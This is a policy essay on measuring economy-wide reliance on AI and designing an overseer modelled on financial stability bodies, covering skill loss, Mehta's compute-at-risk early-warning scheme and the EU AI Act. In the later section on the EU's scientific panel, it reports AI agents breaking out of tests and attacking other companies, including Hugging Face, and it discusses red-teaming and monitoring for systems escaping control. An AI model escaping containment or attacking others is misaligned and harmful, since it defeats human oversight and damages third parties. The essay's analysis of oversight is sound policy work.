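No official business survey asks firms how long they would need to go back to working without AI. The nearest question is in a 2026 survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Among small businesses that used AI, 78 percent said limits on access would slow their growth, and 75 percent said limits would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). However, the Chamber campaigns against restrictions, and a business that expects slower growth does not necessarily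 depend on AI.

Medicine has better evidence about lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to look for growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The researchers counted only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648. This suggests that skill can fade quickly, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier in the second. The study also does not show how soon their skill would return with practice.

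Skills can also disappear because new workers don't acquire them. One law firm in Anthropic's interviews found that its junior lawyers were learning less because AI wrote the first drafts, so it had junior and senior lawyers correct the drafts together, which may help. At Anthropic, junior technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent of the total, according to Business Today. If many firms hired fewer juniors, they would discover the shortage of skilled staff only when today's senior staff retired.

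A loss of ability and a loss of well-being need separate measures. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula for one person who takes advice from an AI system:

disempowerment = what the person could first achieve alone − what the person can now expect to achieve

Both terms use the person's original goals, so that an AI system cannot improve the score by changing what the person wants. Suppose a team could settle 100 insurance claims a week before it had AI. With AI it settles 150, but if it lost the AI today it would settle 60, because people are out of practice. The formula gives 100 − 150 = −50, so by that standard the team is better off. But losing the AI would reduce its output by 90 claims a week. Fifty of those are the gain from AI, and the other 40 are claims the team could once settle unaided.

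A firm would have to work without AI to learn how much it can still produce on its own. It could switch the system off for a day and record how much work got done, how many mistakes people made and how long they took to recover. Hospitals already practice for the loss of their computer records in a similar way. A firm's results would be in hours and units of output, which other firms in the same trade could compare with their own. Such tests cost money, though, and a single day would not show what happens after a month without AI.

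### Why credit is easier to measure

Credit is measured in money, and the closest equivalent for AI is spending. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic valued its own use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that this value overtook the company's monthly staff costs, excluding shares, in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. But the value depends on Anthropic's prices. If Anthropic halved them, the value would halve, even though the company would rely on Claude as much as before. The firms in Jellyfish's data spent only about 2 percent of their engineering budgets on AI coding tools, but that share does not show what would happen if the tools stopped working.

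Statisticians can also check the credit that borrowers report against what lenders report. They could do something similar for AI sales, since each customer's payment is a supplier's revenue. But when a firm loses the ability to do a job itself, no one else records a matching gain, so statisticians can't check that loss in the same way.

Interest rates show officials roughly how risky lenders think a borrower is. AI prices give no similar measure of reliance, because a firm is not charged more for its AI after dismissing the people who could replace it. Officials also have no list of past AI crises to use in choosing a threshold, whereas Borio and Lowe had 38 banking crises.

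Firms could also manipulate the indicators. If a regulator counted decisions that a person approves, a firm could hire someone to approve them without reviewing them. Fixed limits encourage this because firms can stay just below them. The EU's AI Act sets such a limit for "systemic risk", a term it uses in its own sense for a property of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The law presumes that a model has this property if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The limit is attractive mainly because it is easy to check, but Hacker and colleagues point out that it could miss a smaller system on which critical infrastructure depends, and could catch a large model that hardly anyone has built into anything.

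Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to build a better number for the systems that AI developers use internally:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. Mehta would track how fast the leading developers' total was growing, as officials track the credit gap. To discourage manipulation, he would use recent trends as well as fixed limits. He answers the criticism that the scores are only estimates by noting that bank regulators' risk weights are estimates too and have still been useful.

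The reply is fair, but supervisors can eventually compare a risk weight with how many loans went bad. Multiplying the scores can also hide what an overseer needs to know. With equal training compute, a model that scores 0.9 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach gets the same result as one that scores 0.1 and 0.9. The first mainly needs restrictions on what it can do, and the second needs a fallback for its many users. Mehta's total would also rise whenever developers made more powerful systems, even if nobody outside the developers relied on them. It measures how dangerous a faulty model could be, and only the reach score bears on reliance.

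### Finance lacked the figures too

Before 2008 officials had no good figures for "shadow banking", a term coined in 2007 for lending by firms and funds that are not banks. In March 2006 the Federal Reserve had stopped publishing M3, a broad measure of money that included some of the short-term borrowing on which shadow banks depended, because it thought the figures were not worth the cost of collecting. After the crisis, economists at the New York Fed mapped the chains of lending and estimated that American shadow banks had owed roughly $20 trillion at their peak, more than ordinary banks owed. The Financial Stability Board published worldwide figures in 2011, and American hedge funds had to start reporting their borrowing to regulators in 2012.

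Officials produced a usable measure of shadow banking within about four years of deciding that they needed one, despite many of the difficulties that now apply to AI. In 2006, shadow banking had no agreed definition, it crossed national borders, and firms had reasons not to report it.

Parts of AI reliance could probably be measured in the same way. Suppliers already record every request they serve, and their customers have contracts and invoices, so a statistical agency with the right to see these records could estimate fairly quickly how much AI is used and how concentrated its suppliers are. Registers like those European financial firms must keep could include what each firm would fall back on if its AI failed. Agencies could measure human checks and recovery times by testing a sample of firms, which would be slower and more expensive. Even then, the figures might be of limited use in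 an emergency, as the FSB's totals for non-bank finance were in March 2020.

Shadow banking was easier to measure in one respect, because the loans left records. Economists in 2010 could still count what firms had borrowed in 2005. Skill leaves no such record, so unless somebody tests today's doctors and lawyers now, no one will be able to find out in 2035 how well they worked without AI.

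## Who would run such surveillance, and would its warnings be acted on?

Someone would have to order tests of how well people work without AI, publish the results and persuade governments to respond. Few authorities outside finance have that job. Proposals for new AI overseers mostly address other dangers, such as weapons or systems that escape control, but several borrow from the institutions that monitor banks. The European Union has gone beyond proposals and given a panel of scientists the right to issue warnings.

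### A stability board for technology

Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, argued that governments should approach AI the way the IMF, the BIS and the FSB approach finance, by finding and limiting risks to global stability without stopping growth. They called this "technoprudentialism". Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman was then running the AI company Inflection AI.

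They wanted at least three new international arrangements. A scientific body would assess AI as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the climate. The United States and China would work together to slow the spread of dangerous systems, using methods from arms control. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the FSB, would try to prevent AI crises and respond to any that occurred. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, as regulators do with the largest banks, and could have a very dangerous model removed from the internet.

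The new board would share the FSB's purpose but need much more authority, because the FSB's decisions are not binding. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) claims that macroprudential bodies operate largely above normal politics because everyone recognizes that financial stability is too important for politics. The FSF's minutes suggest otherwise, since they show American officials keeping emerging economies out of the forum and resisting closer monitoring of hedge funds. Bremmer and Suleyman's essay was more realistic, conceding that governments lacked the political will to regulate AI and that few powerful groups wanted to contain it.

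They also wanted AI companies to help make the rules and sign any agreement, with governments keeping a final veto. One of them ran an AI company and had an obvious interest in this, though they warned that companies might capture their regulators. An overseer could estimate very little without the companies' data, which is a strong reason to involve them, but a law can make companies hand over data without giving them a say in the conclusions.

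The essay opens with an imagined 2035 in which AI systems run hospitals and operate airlines. The proposed board would step in when something went badly wrong with such systems, but would have little to do in the preceding years, while hospitals and airlines were successfully handing work over to AI.

### Mehta's early-warning system

Mehta, who devised the compute-at-risk score, sets out a much more detailed plan. He thinks AI has two of the problems finance had before 2008. Finding a danger does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and reviewing one model at a time misses dangers that build up across the industry. His plan therefore has a reporting layer and a layer of safety requirements.

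In the reporting layer, people who find a problem, such as a company's own testers, outside researchers or government evaluators, would report it to a government coordinator. Reports would cover dangerous capabilities (such as help with cyber attacks), signs that a system is escaping control, security breaches such as stolen models, and hidden faults in a system's goals or training. The coordinator would judge how serious each report was and send it to one of four expert groups, which would be independent of the companies and already have a plan for responding. In the United States, Mehta would have the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do the technical work. Neither can currently force companies to report, so he proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

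The requirements depend on three measures. One is compute-at-risk, which multiplies a model's training compute by its scores for autonomy and reach. Cumulative red-team hours estimate how thoroughly people have tested the model by attacking it. Mehta gives less weight to testers who work for the company or have limited access:

weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

The alignment robustness score, from 0 to 1, shows how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to trick it or when it faces unfamiliar, lengthy tasks. Mehta works through an invented research agent that about 400 of a company's staff use:

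| Measure | The agent's result | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Weighted red-team hours | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment robustness | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The agent's training took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Multiplying that by Mehta's best estimates of the agent's autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier. But the estimates have wide ranges because the company has not fully disclosed what the agent can do. Mehta uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25, which puts the agent in the strictest tier. Under this rule, a company that reveals less gets a worse score. If the IMF had followed it in 2006, it would have treated the missing data on who held the credit risk as a reason for concern and could not have reassured its members.

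Testers spent 1,680 hours on the agent. The company's own staff did 1,200 of them, which count as only 360 because their independence score is 0.3. The coordinator would respond by restricting the agent's network access, stopping it from writing to the company's software, and requiring an independent evaluation before it could have more users. The limits are only illustrative, but they would let a company reach 1,000 weighted hours with about 3,300 hours of testing by its own staff, roughly two people's work for a year, and no outside testers. A separate minimum for independent testing would prevent this.

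Mehta also proposes a Capability Surge Index to do what the credit-to-GDP gap does for banks. It would track how fast the leading developers' total compute-at-risk was rising, along with their models' results on tests of dangerous capabilities and on standard agent tasks. The coordinator would tighten requirements for everyone when the index rose quickly and relax them when progress slowed. It could depart from the index but would have to explain why publicly, as bank regulators must. Mehta would measure growth over weeks or a few quarters, because AI changes much faster than credit.

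Autonomy scores are relative to the most autonomous system so far, so if every company's systems became much more autonomous at the same pace, their scores would stay the same and the compute-at-risk part of the index would not register the change. The tests of agents' abilities should partly make up for this. Mehta regards the moving reference point as an advantage, but it is a serious flaw for a macroprudential overseer, who most needs to notice when companies change together.

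### Seven ways it could fail

Mehta identifies seven ways in which the system could fail, and suggests remedies for each:

| What could go wrong | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Companies influence the regulator by lobbying and hiring its officials | Waiting periods before officials can join AI companies, disclosure of private meetings, technical staff who can check companies' claims |
| A government uses the system to spy on companies, coerce them or punish those out of favor | Legal limits on how it uses reports, collection of as little data as possible, court review, laws that expire unless legislators renew them |
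| Only large companies can afford to comply | Lighter rules for less capable systems, grants, free compliance software |
| Some countries stay outside | Shared minimum standards, recognition of one another's rules, pressure through export controls |
| Rules slow useful research or drive it underground | Cost-benefit reviews, and rules that cover only the most advanced projects and main suppliers of computing power |
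| Companies race to pass a milestone before stricter rules apply, or hide their progress | Gradual tightening based on past growth, audits, penalties for false reports |
| Companies improve their scores without reducing the danger | Standard scoring tables, publication of companies' own scores beside the standard ones, outside audits |

He considers the last of these the most important. Banks had the same opportunity, because they could choose favorable assumptions when calculating their own risk. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor, so banks can no longer use their own models to reduce their risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives.

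Most proposals of this kind give less attention to the danger from governments. Mehta points out that a hostile government could inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily under a friendlier one. This is a good reason to limit what the coordinator collects and not to make an export-control agency the recipient. But laws that expire are poorly suited to slow dangers, because a parliament that let the law lapse once would interrupt the records. Economists could calculate the credit gap only because statisticians had kept records for decades.

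### From models to the people who rely on them

Mehta's system covers only AI that developers use inside their own companies, for research, testing and production. He sensibly starts there because companies often use their most capable systems internally before selling them, and most regulation applies only when a product goes on sale. He suggests extending the system to released products later.

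Even the extended version would not measure an economy's reliance on AI, because it would still score models and not the organizations that use them. Reach scores are also relative to the most popular model. If that model has 100 million users and its rival has 50 million, their scores are 1 and 0.5, and would stay the same if both doubled their users. Comparing every year with a fixed base year, as statisticians do for prices, would correct this, but the number of users would still be a poor measure of reliance.

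An overseer of reliance would have to collect data on recovery times from users and on spare capacity from suppliers, and track both for years. Cutting a dangerous agent off from the network is a good way to contain it, but cutting off a model that hospitals depend on would cause the failure the overseer was trying to prevent. The overseer would instead have to act mostly on users, by requiring them to keep staff in practice or pay for a fallback.

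### Europe's systemic-risk rules

The EU's 2024 AI Act already places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules and can fine companies.

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on the models. Hacker and colleagues consider several readings of "specific" and reluctantly conclude that a danger counts only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in others. On that reading, if thousands of clinics depended on an ordinary model no more dangerous than its competitors, their dependence would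 not be a systemic risk, however much harm a failure would do. A model can also lose its status when better ones appear, even if just as many people still depend on it.

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by imposing its strictest duties on any online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, even if its technology is ordinary. Hacker and colleagues prefer that approach. They would define systemic risk broadly in the AI Act and decide separately which companies should bear the heaviest duties. Their framework includes AI embedded in institutions such as courts and the police, which is closer to reliance than anything in the AI Act's definition.

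The Act takes some account of reach. When deciding whether to classify a model as systemic, the Commission can consider its number of registered users, among other things, and could bring in a very popular model this way. The duties would still fall on the developer, who cannot know whether a hospital has kept its radiologists. The code of practice that the Commission offers developers concentrates on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

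### The panel that can raise an alert

The Act also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) reports that the Commission appointed its 60 members on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. Members may not have conflicts of interest with AI companies or take instructions from anyone.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes, but it does not have to do any of these.

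Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from its scientific panel for a year, until it gained its full powers in August 2026. But it appointed the 60 experts only two months before that year ended, which left it without its planned source of warnings for ten months.

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal questions on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some questions concerned safety, outside testing and how companies monitor models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published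 summaries of their training data.

After AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other companies, including Hugging Face, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called a special meeting of the scientific panel on October 9. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered every case in which a model had escaped, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed. In late November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* described this work and mentioned no qualified alert. The Commission was already investigating, so the episode does not show how it would respond to an unexpected or unwelcome warning.

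The requests show how hard it is to get an overview even when companies must report incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had received reports but lacked the whole picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. A hospital that slowly lost its ability to work without AI would have no incident to report.

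Companies also have legal grounds to resist. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches these cases. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers think it covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Reliance would raise a different legal problem. The models people rely on are plainly on the market, but they may not be "systemic" under the Act.

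### What an AI overseer could copy

An AI overseer would have to examine the most powerful countries and companies as closely as the others, which the IMF failed to do before 2008. Having the same rules for everyone does not guarantee this. In 2007 the IMF adopted a decision that allowed staff to label a country's currency "fundamentally misaligned". According to Blustein, some officials wanted to label several big countries' currencies to show that they were being fair. Senior managers refused to label the dollar, and the yen was not labelled either. The Executive Board would not label even the currency of the Maldives, because it seemed wrong to single out such a small country. In September 2008, staff had a report ready that labelled China's currency, but the IMF held it back after Lehman's bankruptcy, when Washington badly needed China's help.

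Blustein proposed letting independent tribunals, like those of the World Trade Organization, decide when a country was endangering others and impose penalties, which might include higher capital requirements for that country's banks. He doubted that governments would agree, and thought a larger staff and a full-time chair for the FSB were more realistic. More than two thirds of the FSB's staff were then on loan from its members and from international institutions. Unlike the FSF, the EU can fine a foreign company that sells in its market. But it has no such power over the governments that decide how far their own hospitals and tax offices rely on AI.

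Dissent would be easier to protect in a body of outside experts than among IMF staff who feared for their careers. But an alert from the EU's panel needs 31 votes if all 60 members take part, so a lone critic like Raghuram Rajan could not send one. Even asking the Commission to obtain documents requires the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office can refuse. A high threshold makes sense for an alert that could lead to fines. For slow dangers, where the evidence is usually weak, the panel could also publish the views of outvoted members, as some central banks do after interest rate decisions.

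Someone must also be responsible for acting on each warning, as the fate of the IMF's 2006 paper on bank losses showed. The EU's code of practice asks developers to assign this responsibility inside their companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it has worked. Companies must also fund these roles and promote a "healthy risk culture", which might protect an employee who reports bad news. Mehta similarly assigns each kind of report to a group with a plan. Both schemes assign responsibility only for one model's faults, so nobody would be responsible for acting on a report that most accountants could no longer check a tax return by hand.

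An overseer should also be able to demand a public answer. The Commission can leave an alert from its own panel unanswered, but governments that receive a formal recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board must act on it or explain why they haven't. Placing the same duty on the Commission would take one sentence in the AI Act. The Commission could still disagree with an alert, but its answer would leave a record that journalists and members of parliament could use.

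### What it would lack

Central banks usually have legal protection from political instructions and their own income. An overseer of AI would probably depend on a ministry's budget, which could leave it open to political redirection. The American government founded CAISI as a safety institute and in 2025 redirected it toward standards and innovation, which Mehta thinks could make it reluctant to enforce anything. In Europe, the panel's experts are independent but can only advise. The AI Office has the powers, but it works on innovation as well as enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Independence alone would not be enough, since the Federal Reserve was independent in 2006 and did not act.

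An AI overseer would also have no equivalent of emergency lending. Mehta concedes that nothing could make up for the failure of safeguards if a badly behaved system spread, and concludes that precautions matter more for AI than for banks. To limit the harm from reliance on AI, a government could reserve some computing capacity for hospitals and payment systems. This would help if a supplier went bankrupt or lost a data center, but it would do little if the model were at fault and the people who used to do the work had left.

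Central banks and bank supervisors can slow a boom by raising interest rates or capital requirements, which affect most borrowers through a fairly small number of lenders. A government could tax AI use or limit data centers, but this would slow valuable cancer-screening programs along with careless ones. A rule that organizations doing critical work must keep a tested fallback would be more targeted, and its cost would rise as they handed over more of that work to AI. Nobody has tried such a rule on a large scale, so its effect on adoption is unknown.

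Mehta wants his requirements to loosen in quiet periods, partly because rules that sometimes relax are more likely to survive changes of government. A bank can safely run down some of its spare capital when lending slows, but the same reasoning does not apply to reliance on AI, because a slower year for AI does not bring back skills that people have already lost.

### Without a crash

Governments created the Financial Stability Forum after the Asian crisis and the Financial Stability Board after the crash of 2008. If reliance on AI grows without any disaster, they may never see a need for an overseer. The EU's AI Act is a partial counterexample, because legislators passed it before AI had caused a disaster on that scale. Since the law already existed, the Commission could send its questions within months of AI agents starting to attack other companies.

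Those attacks are still drawing attention to sudden dangers. According to the Commission, the panel is starting with model evaluation, cyber attacks, weapons, loss of control, and manipulation and "socio-technical" risks. The last category might cover reliance, but the Commission does not mention reliance. Big outages could serve as smaller crises that show who can carry on without a supplier. However, officials can forget such lessons quickly, as they did after a hedge fund nearly collapsed in 1998.

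### Who would fight the warning

Many groups had an interest in credit booms continuing, and at least as many would have an interest in growing reliance on AI. If customers took a warning seriously, AI suppliers would lose sales and the customers would lose the savings from employing fewer people. Governments would be reluctant to discourage something that raised output. Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Suleyman wrote that "all incentives point toward continued inaction".

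Companies should be able to challenge warnings about AI, because most early warnings of banking crises are false and those about AI would probably be no better. Mehta provides for court review when a coordinator puts a company in the strictest category. But court challenges can also deter regulators, as in finance, where MetLife won its case against American regulators and they have not designated a non-bank company since. A warning that asks for modest precautions will meet less resistance. An order to stop using a system threatens profits immediately, but a yearly exercise without it takes a few days' work and may reveal a weakness managers would want to know about. Insurers and customers who would suffer from an outage might even support such exercises.

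### False assurance

Official figures can make people feel safer than they are. Mehta raises this objection to his own system and concedes that its scores are "estimates layered on estimates". He replies that he borrowed only the purpose of the bank rules and that pilot exercises would show whether the measures work.

In one of the exercises Mehta describes, an insider steals an internal system, and in another, attackers tamper with a model's training. He would record how quickly people sorted the reports, how many adopted the fixes, how long the attackers stayed inside, and how good the disclosures were. These results would show whether the reporting layer works, but not whether a model with a high compute-at-risk score does more harm than one with a low score. Without that check, the scores could be as misleading as the test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed for 24 quarters in a row.

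When figures are poor, officials could still publish a range, state what they don't know, and count secrecy against a company, as Mehta does. His rule of using the worst end of the range is probably the best protection against false assurance in any of these proposals. It would be just as useful for measuring reliance on AI, since an organization that had never tested how it would work without AI would be scored as unable to.

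### Could existing regulators do it?

Medical and aviation regulators already know the hospitals and airlines they supervise, and can inspect them and impose conditions on them. A new body would take years to learn as much, and might become another office whose warnings nobody has to act on.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* why these regulators may struggle on their own. The rules they examined, which were the EU's AI Act and British rules for online platforms, data protection and finance, generally assume that the regulated organization understands the risks of its work and can control them. With AI, the developer knows the model's flaws but not how a customer will use it, the customer may not know the flaws, and another firm in between may have altered the model. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators need authority over the whole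 chain, and that checking for problems afterwards works badly when systems act by themselves. Microsoft, which such rules would affect, helped pay for the research, though the conclusion hardly favors the company.

European financial supervisors already have some of this authority because they can inspect important technology suppliers, which suggests that existing regulators can adapt if legislators give them the powers. But a health regulator with the same powers would still see only hospitals, and could not know whether the hospitals' backup supplier had promised the same spare capacity to banks.

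Competition authorities and statistical agencies look across industries, but neither could do the whole job. A competition authority looks mainly at prices and choice, so it might see nothing wrong with ten rival products that all ran on the same model. Statistical agencies already survey more than a million businesses, and firms answer partly because the agencies promise not to pass individual replies to regulators. An agency could therefore publish how many firms have no fallback, but not which ones, and it would lose the firms' trust if it enforced rules.

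These gaps justify a small coordinating body more than a large new regulator. It could combine the agencies' figures with what regulators know about suppliers, publish its findings, and require each regulator to respond. Regulators would keep the power to act, since they know what a hospital or an airline can safely change. But they could ignore the body's advice, as members of the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can ignore the council's.
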